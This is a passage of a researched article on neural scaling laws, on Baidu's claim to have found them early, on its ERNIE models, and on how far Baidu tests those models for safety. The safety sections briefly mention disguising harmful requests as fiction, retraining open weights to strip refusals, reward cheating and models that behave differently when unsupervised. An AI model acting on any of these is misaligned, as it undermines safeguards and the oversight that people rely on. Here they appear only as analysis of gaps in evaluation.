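where N is the number of parameters and c the irreducible error. They objected that the Baidu team had to search over networks at full scale to exhibit its law, which made the law expensive to use. Their own formula could forecast. Fitted to networks with at most a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data, it predicted the error of the larger ones on ImageNet and on a collection of Wikipedia text with an average deviation under 5%.

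The law for computation came from OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that loss falls as a power law, with exponents of 0.076 in parameters, 0.095 in data and 0.050 in computation. Ten times the computation, allocated well, cuts the loss by about 11%. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI later used a law of this kind to forecast GPT-4's final loss accurately from models that had used as little as a ten-thousandth of the computation.

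Kaplan and colleagues also studied how to divide a fixed budget of computation between a larger model and more data, and concluded that most of any increase should go to the model. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found instead that model and data should grow in equal proportion, in the paper that introduced the Chinchilla model. *Is the scaling race finally on*, a forum post from the week after, attributes the change mostly to better schedules for adjusting the learning rate, which made extra data more effective. Hoffmann's loss formula has the same three terms as the one Rosenfeld and colleagues had proposed.

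### Why Baidu and OpenAI disagreed about data

In the Baidu paper, data grows faster than model size, while the reverse is true in the OpenAI paper. The table uses the exponents from both papers, and Hoffmann's, to show how much more data goes with a model ten times larger.

| Researchers | What they looked for | Extra data for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues (word models) | The size with the lowest error on a fixed amount of text | 28 times |
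| Kaplan and colleagues | Enough text to keep a model of given size from overfitting | 5.5 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues | The lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation | 2.3 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | The lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation | 10 times |

Only the last two rows address the same question, and there Hoffmann's result replaced Kaplan's. Baidu's researchers had a fixed amount of text and no set limit on computation, so they could train each candidate until it stopped improving. OpenAI's problem assumed ample text but limited computation, so the best policy was to train a large model and stop well before it stopped improving, which uses little data for the model's size.

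Overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones, is closer to Baidu's question, and the gap between 28 and 5.5 needs another explanation. The Baidu team removed most of the usual safeguards against memorising, so an oversized network would tend to do worse than smaller ones in the team's search. Kaplan and colleagues stopped training when the error on held-out text was lowest, which reduces the harm from excess size. That probably explains part of the difference, and the change from recurrent networks to transformers may explain more.

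### The recollections

The claim that Baidu discovered scaling laws first rests partly on the memories of two of its former researchers. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei recalls that soon after joining Baidu in late 2014, he gave the speech networks more layers and more data and saw them keep improving. He adds, "I didn't measure things precisely in those days". *Did China’s Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI*, a news article reposted on Sensi Tech Hub, reports that the interview revived the question of who came first.

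Greg Diamos, a co-author of the 2017 paper, gives a fuller account in Nutanix's *Creating AI to Give People Superpowers* (2024). Jesse Engel, a materials scientist at the laboratory, varied all the settings of the speech system and plotted its accuracy against its size and the amount of data. Diamos later inherited a group of about 40 researchers, who spent a year trying to disprove the result and couldn't. He says that Amodei understood what the result meant and applied it to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

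Diamos dates the paper to 2016, a year too early, so he does not remember the order of events perfectly. Amodei had left Baidu about two years before the paper appeared. He credits OpenAI's work for his own conviction, which he dates to the first GPT model in the podcast and to GPT-2 in an interview with the investment firm a16z. The accounts are consistent if he left Baidu with an informal impression from the speech work and his OpenAI colleagues later measured the effect themselves. Neither man's account shows that OpenAI built on the published Baidu curves.

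Amodei also says that OpenAI's 2020 paper, on which he is the last-named author, first showed scaling for language. That is wrong for data alone, because Hestness and colleagues had published power laws for word and character models two years earlier. But the OpenAI paper also covered model size and computation, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude, and a company could use it to decide what to build with a given budget. Baidu has a good claim to the first broad demonstration of the data law in deep learning, but the laws that laboratories now use to plan large training runs began with Rosenfeld's and OpenAI's work.

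### Can the exponent be changed?

Hestness and colleagues found nothing that made the slope steeper, and suggested that others try filtering the data. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) took up that idea, arguing that if researchers could rank examples by how much each one adds and discard the lowest-ranked, error could in theory fall exponentially with the number kept. In experiments on ImageNet and two smaller image collections, error fell faster than a power law. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) countered that the usual ranking scores fail when researchers keep 30% of the data or less, which is where the largest gains should be.

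More recent work has mostly refined the theory. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) derives conditions under which discarding data helps, and checks them on ImageNet. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) proposes that pruning or reordering the data could improve the exponent, but does not test this. Selecting data can clearly improve a model, but it is still unknown whether it can steepen the curve for large language models.

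Theorists have begun to explain why the slopes are so shallow. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from two properties of text. The correlation between words n places apart weakens as n^(−b), and the uncertainty about the next word, given the previous n words, falls towards a limit, with the remaining gap shrinking as n^(−g). A model can learn only correlations that stand out from chance, and with m words of training text the noise in those correlations shrinks as m^(−1/2). Setting n^(−b) equal to m^(−1/2) shows that the model can use context up to a distance of about m^(1/(2b)) words. Substituting that distance for n in the second law gives an avoidable loss that falls as m^(−g/(2b)).

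For a collection of simple children's stories, the measured values were g = 0.325 and b = 0.88, which predict an exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Transformers trained on these texts matched both predictions, though the test only covered contexts of up to a few tens of words. The result supports the Baidu team's suspicion that the slope comes from the structure of the problem.

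Liu and Gore (2026) argue instead, in *Neural Scaling Universality*, that the exponent for data is always about one third in current language models. They attribute this to the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities, and argue that the text affects only the height of the curve. Their best evidence is Hoffmann's data, where the original fit gave 0.28 and a later one 0.37. They assume that a model sees each piece of text about once, whereas Cagnetta and colleagues study models limited by a fixed supply of text, so both could be right in their own settings. Neither group's figures can be compared with Baidu's −0.066, because both groups subtract the irreducible error first, and the remaining error falls more steeply.

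Both theories imply that architecture should matter little among today's language models, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review, also concludes that fitted exponents seem to depend more on the data than on details of design. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) cites one exception in models of the forces between atoms, where building the problem's symmetries into the network changed the exponents for data, parameters and computation. The optimizer may matter too. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) raised the model-size exponent from 0.12 to 0.31 in a simplified mathematical model by changing only the optimizer, but they leave open whether this holds for large language models.

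Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) challenge the conventional view most directly in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, and they name the Baidu paper among the sources of that view. They trained transformers that gain layers partway through training. At 10^18 operations, a standard transformer needed 1.30 times as much computation as a growing one to reach the same loss, and at 10^20 it needed 1.55 times as much. The ratio would have stayed constant if growth had only shifted the height of the curve. A further run, with eight times the computation of the largest in the fit, landed slightly below the predicted curve. The team tuned each design separately and found that reusing the standard transformer's settings could hide the gain.

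Their ratios imply an exponent only about 4% steeper. The two exponents for word models in the Baidu appendix, −0.066 and −0.070, differ by more than that, and Hestness and colleagues treated them as equal. The comparison is inexact because Chen's exponent is for computation and Baidu's is for data, but an effect this small would probably have gone undetected in the 2017 experiments.

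## The ERNIE models and what Baidu means by safe AI

Baidu's speech and scaling work came from California, but its main language models came from its language-technology teams in Beijing. ERNIE (文心, Wenxin) first appeared in 2019 as a variation on BERT, a language model Google had released the year before. Google hid some of the tokens in a sentence (single characters in Chinese) and trained BERT to fill them in, while Baidu's researchers hid whole names and phrases.

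In the sentence 哈尔滨是黑龙江的省会, "Harbin is the capital of Heilongjiang", the first three characters are Harbin's name. If only the middle one is missing, leaving 哈_滨, the network can restore 尔 from the characters on either side without having learned anything about Heilongjiang. If all three are missing, it has to use the rest of the sentence, and it must have learned which city is the provincial capital. On a Chinese test of whether one sentence follows from another, ERNIE scored 78.4% and BERT 77.2%. Baidu had also trained ERNIE on more varied Chinese text, so the new way of hiding words explains only part of this small gain.

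Later versions of ERNIE learned to predict the next piece of text, as ChatGPT does. Baidu presented its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, on 16 March 2023 and opened it to the public on 31 August, after regulators approved it.

Robin Li at first kept the models closed. ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026) reports that he repeatedly called open-source AI a "wealth trap", and attributes his change of mind to competition from DeepSeek and other companies that gave their models away. On 30 June 2025 Baidu released the weights (the trained parameters) of its ERNIE 4.5 models, so that anyone could run them without going through Baidu. The largest text model in the family has 300 billion parameters but uses only 47 billion for each token, according to Baidu's model card, *ERNIE-4.5-300B-A47B*. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router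 sends each token to only a few of many sub-networks.

ERNIE 5.0 followed in January 2026. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that interprets and generates text, images, video and sound. It has over a trillion parameters, fewer than 3% of them active at a time. On 5 November 2026 Baidu released the weights of a smaller model with 280 billion parameters, 14 billion of them active per token. It was trained on 33.5 trillion tokens, according to Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026). ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, a version with further training for programming and office work, came out on 11 November through Baidu's cloud service (TechNode, *Baidu opens API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview*, 2026). Baidu released the weights of this version on 24 November (TechNode, *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context*, 2026).

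It is unclear how much of this work Baidu Research did. The 2019 paper lists its authors' affiliation only as Baidu, and the 2026 report credits "ERNIE Team, Baidu". The clearest link is Haifeng Wang, the head of Baidu Research, who is listed first among the hundreds of contributors to ERNIE 5.0.

In August 2026 Li promised to return ERNIE to the top tier, which implied that it had dropped out. Baidu's own figures for ERNIE 5.0 fit that reading. Across 21 language tests, it beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on 12 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 9. It was strongest on short factual questions, scoring 74.0% on one English test against Gemini's 69.3%, but Gemini did better on all six science, mathematics and programming tests. Baidu compared ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base with models of similar size from DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi. It led in several areas, according to 智东西's *280B总参数、14B激活！百度开源文心5.5 Flash Base，拿下同尺寸SOTA*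 (2026). This makes it competitive among mid-sized models, but can't show that ERNIE has returned to the top tier.

### Three meanings of "safe"

Baidu's many statements about safe AI concern different things. Content safety means preventing a model from producing output that the law or the provider forbids. Ethical principles are general statements about what AI should be for and whom it should serve. Frontier safety means testing for and limiting severe harm from the most capable models, such as help with weapons or loss of human control. Baidu's record is most extensive on content safety, which the law largely requires, and least extensive on frontier safety.

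### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known remark on AI risk by anyone at Baidu came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist, at a conference in San Jose in March 2015. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. His point was that nobody could do useful work on the problem yet, and he did not say that killer robots were impossible.

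Later that month Li put the comparison to Elon Musk at the Boao Forum, a conference on the Chinese island of Hainan. Musk rejected it and compared AI to nuclear energy, which is much easier to release than to contain. The computer scientist Stuart Russell offered a different Mars analogy in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), likening AI research to a project to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Companies were already spending billions to build human-level AI, so he thought its risks should be considered before it was built.

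Ng and Russell disagreed mainly about whether early work could achieve anything, and later work weakened Ng's argument. In June 2016 Dario Amodei, who had recently left Ng's laboratory for Google, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with five co-authors. The paper listed problems that researchers could study on existing systems, such as how to stop a program from earning its reward by cheating. Ng spoke for himself, though, and left Baidu in 2017, so his remark is evidence of the mood in the Sunnyvale laboratory's early years but not of Baidu's current position.

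### Principles, a partnership and a committee

Li set out Baidu's position in four principles at a big-data conference in Guiyang in May 2018. AI must above all be safe and controllable; it should give people more equal access to technology; it should help them learn and grow instead of replacing them; and its final aim should be to bring them more freedom and opportunity. He illustrated the first principle with a self-driving car, which could become a weapon if hackers took it over.

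Li's four principles are too general to test. They do not specify a measurement, a person responsible or anything Baidu would refuse to build. None of them mentions privacy, although many Chinese internet users had objected two months before the speech when Li said that Chinese people were often willing to trade privacy for convenience.

Li's example has since become easier to check, because Baidu now runs a large robotaxi service, Apollo Go. In November 2026 he said that its safety record was about ten times as good as that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). That claim covers accidents, not failures of control like the one in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. At least 100 of the cars reportedly stopped in live traffic, some on elevated roads, and passengers had to wait for police and Baidu staff, according to the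 AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu. Police reported no injuries, so the incident would barely affect an accident rate, but a fleet that runs on shared software can stop all at once, which human drivers do not do.

In October 2018 Baidu became the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI, a group that American technology companies had founded to discuss good practice. It let its membership lapse in 2020. *Wired* reported that the stated reason was cost, and also noted worsening relations between China and the United States. The fee is unlikely to have been a serious burden for a company of Baidu's size, but no public evidence establishes another motive. Leaving mainly meant losing a forum for discussion, since membership had not obliged Baidu to test its models in any particular way.

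Baidu set up a technology ethics committee in 2023, the same year the Chinese government issued rules requiring one at organisations that do ethically sensitive research, including some work on AI. The committee's existence shows mainly that Baidu followed the rules, though the committee may well do useful work. A published case in which it delayed or changed a model would be evidence of its influence.

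### What ERNIE must do under Chinese law

Content safety is much more concrete. China's interim measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, two weeks before ERNIE Bot opened to the public. They make providers responsible for what their models produce and require output to uphold "core socialist values". A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

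A technical document of February 2024 set numerical requirements for these duties, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. It lists 31 risks, including subversion, the promotion of terrorism, discrimination, breaches of privacy and inaccurate answers. A provider must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The provider also needs two lists of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first list and, so that it cannot pass by refusing everything, no more than 5% of the second.

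In a 2026 study in *PNAS Nexus*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. ERNIE Bot refused about 32% of them and DeepSeek's model about 36%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. The researchers interpret the refusals as censorship, though a regulator could see them as compliance. ERNIE Bot's refusal rate is good evidence that Baidu can make a model avoid a subject when the law requires it, but it is not evidence of whether ERNIE would help someone make a weapon.

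### What Baidu's technical documents measure

Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* has long sections on architecture, training and evaluation but none on safety. It contains two relevant items. The first is a statement that filters removed "low-quality and unsafe content" from the training data. The report does not define "unsafe" or state how much the filters removed.

The other is the row for a test called AdvBench in a table of speech results. AdvBench is a list of 520 harmful requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions. In VoiceBench, the collection of speech tests that Baidu used, a synthetic voice reads the requests aloud, and the test counts how many the model refuses. ERNIE 5.0 scored 99.23, which would be 516 refusals out of 520. Gemini 3 Pro scored 98.46, which would be 512, and two other systems scored 100.

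Every system scores above 98 on this test, so it can't separate safer models from less safe ones. The requests are also blunt, and a real attacker would disguise them, for instance as fiction or as a series of harmless-looking steps. ERNIE 5.0 scored 98.65 before its final training stages, almost as high as the finished model. That is odd, because models usually learn to refuse in those stages, and Baidu gives no explanation.

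The larger gap is that Wang and colleagues report no red-teaming (attempts by testers to break the model's safeguards) and no measurement of whether the model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They also report no test of whether it behaves differently when it appears to be unsupervised. Baidu may have run such tests privately. But the report gives results for dozens of other abilities, including counting objects in pictures, so lack of space is not a good explanation for the omission.

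These tests matter more for open models, because a company can't recall weights once people have downloaded them. ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base is the raw model from the end of pre-training, before any training in how to respond to requests. Baidu presents this as an advantage for developers, who can add whatever behaviour they want without paying for pre-training. The argument is reasonable, and other companies publish raw models too, but releasing a model in this form leaves the user to decide whether it refuses anything. None of the seven headings on the release page concerns safety.

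The later Preview version has had further training, but anyone with the weights can train it again and remove its refusals. Its licence, Apache 2.0, places almost no limits on use, while the raw model has separate terms. Baidu's filters and its duties as a registered provider apply to the service it runs in China, not to copies of the model run abroad. Once Li decided to open the models, Baidu could no longer enforce content safety by itself, and the main safeguard it still controlled was testing for dangerous abilities before release.

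### Promises about severe risk

Baidu has signed the less demanding of two sets of voluntary commitments on frontier safety. The more demanding set came from the Seoul summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks defining the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those levels. Zhipu AI was the only company from mainland China among the original signatories. A few others joined later, but Baidu did not.

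In December 2024 Baidu was one of 17 Chinese companies to sign the AI Safety Commitments of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body with close links to the government. The signatories promised to set up safety teams, red-team models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be open about what their models can and can't do, and support research on frontier safety. Much of this resembles the Seoul text, but the commitments omit its threshold and the promise to stop that went with it.

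Baidu's public record on the commitments it did sign is weak. ERNIE 5.0 came out thirteen months later, and its technical report does not mention red-teaming. Baidu could have kept its promise to test without publishing the results, but the omission is harder to reconcile with its promise of openness.

A brief search in December 2026 found no Baidu framework with risk thresholds, though Baidu may have published one under another name. Such a document would not be unusual in China. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with "red lines" and early-warning levels in July 2025.

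Baidu is also missing from the main outside rankings. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, has independent experts grade companies for its AI Safety Index in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. Both 2025 editions covered Zhipu AI and DeepSeek, and the second added Alibaba. No Chinese company scored above a D. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index of December 2025, which scored 13 companies on 100 questions about disclosure, also included Alibaba and DeepSeek but not Baidu. Nobody has therefore examined Baidu's practices with the methods used on its competitors, so its absence doesn't show that those practices are poor. Baidu has also been under less pressure to publish as a result.

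### Can regulation do the work?

At a forum in Beijing in May 2023, Li gave a reason for caring less about speculative dangers. He said that the greatest threat to humanity was the unforeseeable risks of ceasing to innovate, not the uncertainty that innovation brings. This is an argument against a halt but not against testing, which delays a release by weeks and lets research continue.

A better defence of Baidu is that voluntary safety frameworks are less needed in China. American companies write their own safety policies largely because no regulator has to approve a chatbot before launch. Baidu needed approval to open ERNIE Bot to the public, and the authorities can order it to change or withdraw the service. A legal duty is harder to abandon than a company's promise, and a company that already answers to a regulator gains less from publishing promises.

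The defence works well for content safety, but for frontier safety it depends on whether the state tests for severe harm. The 31 risks in the standard overwhelmingly concern the content a model produces. The interim measures also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, so an internal model could become dangerous without the rules ever applying to it. When the state does assess a model, it doesn't publish the results, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the assessment was.

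Chinese policy has begun to address these risks. In September 2026 the government issued *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), written by TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards. It warns of automated cyberattacks and of AI systems that improve themselves faster than people can foresee or control. Preventing loss of control is one of its principles, and its appendices explain how to grade risks and manage AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. An editor's note in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) describes the framework as an outline of principles. The framework is guidance, so Baidu is not legally required to follow it.

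Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported in July that the authorities are also building a safety benchmark for AI models. The concerns he names are data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Both are real problems, but they are closer to the existing content rules than to weapons or loss of control. Thorbecke (2026), in the Bloomberg column *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor issue. Baidu's November releases show little sign of that pressure. A mandatory test for dangerous abilities before a company releases a model's weights would make the argument from regulation much stronger.
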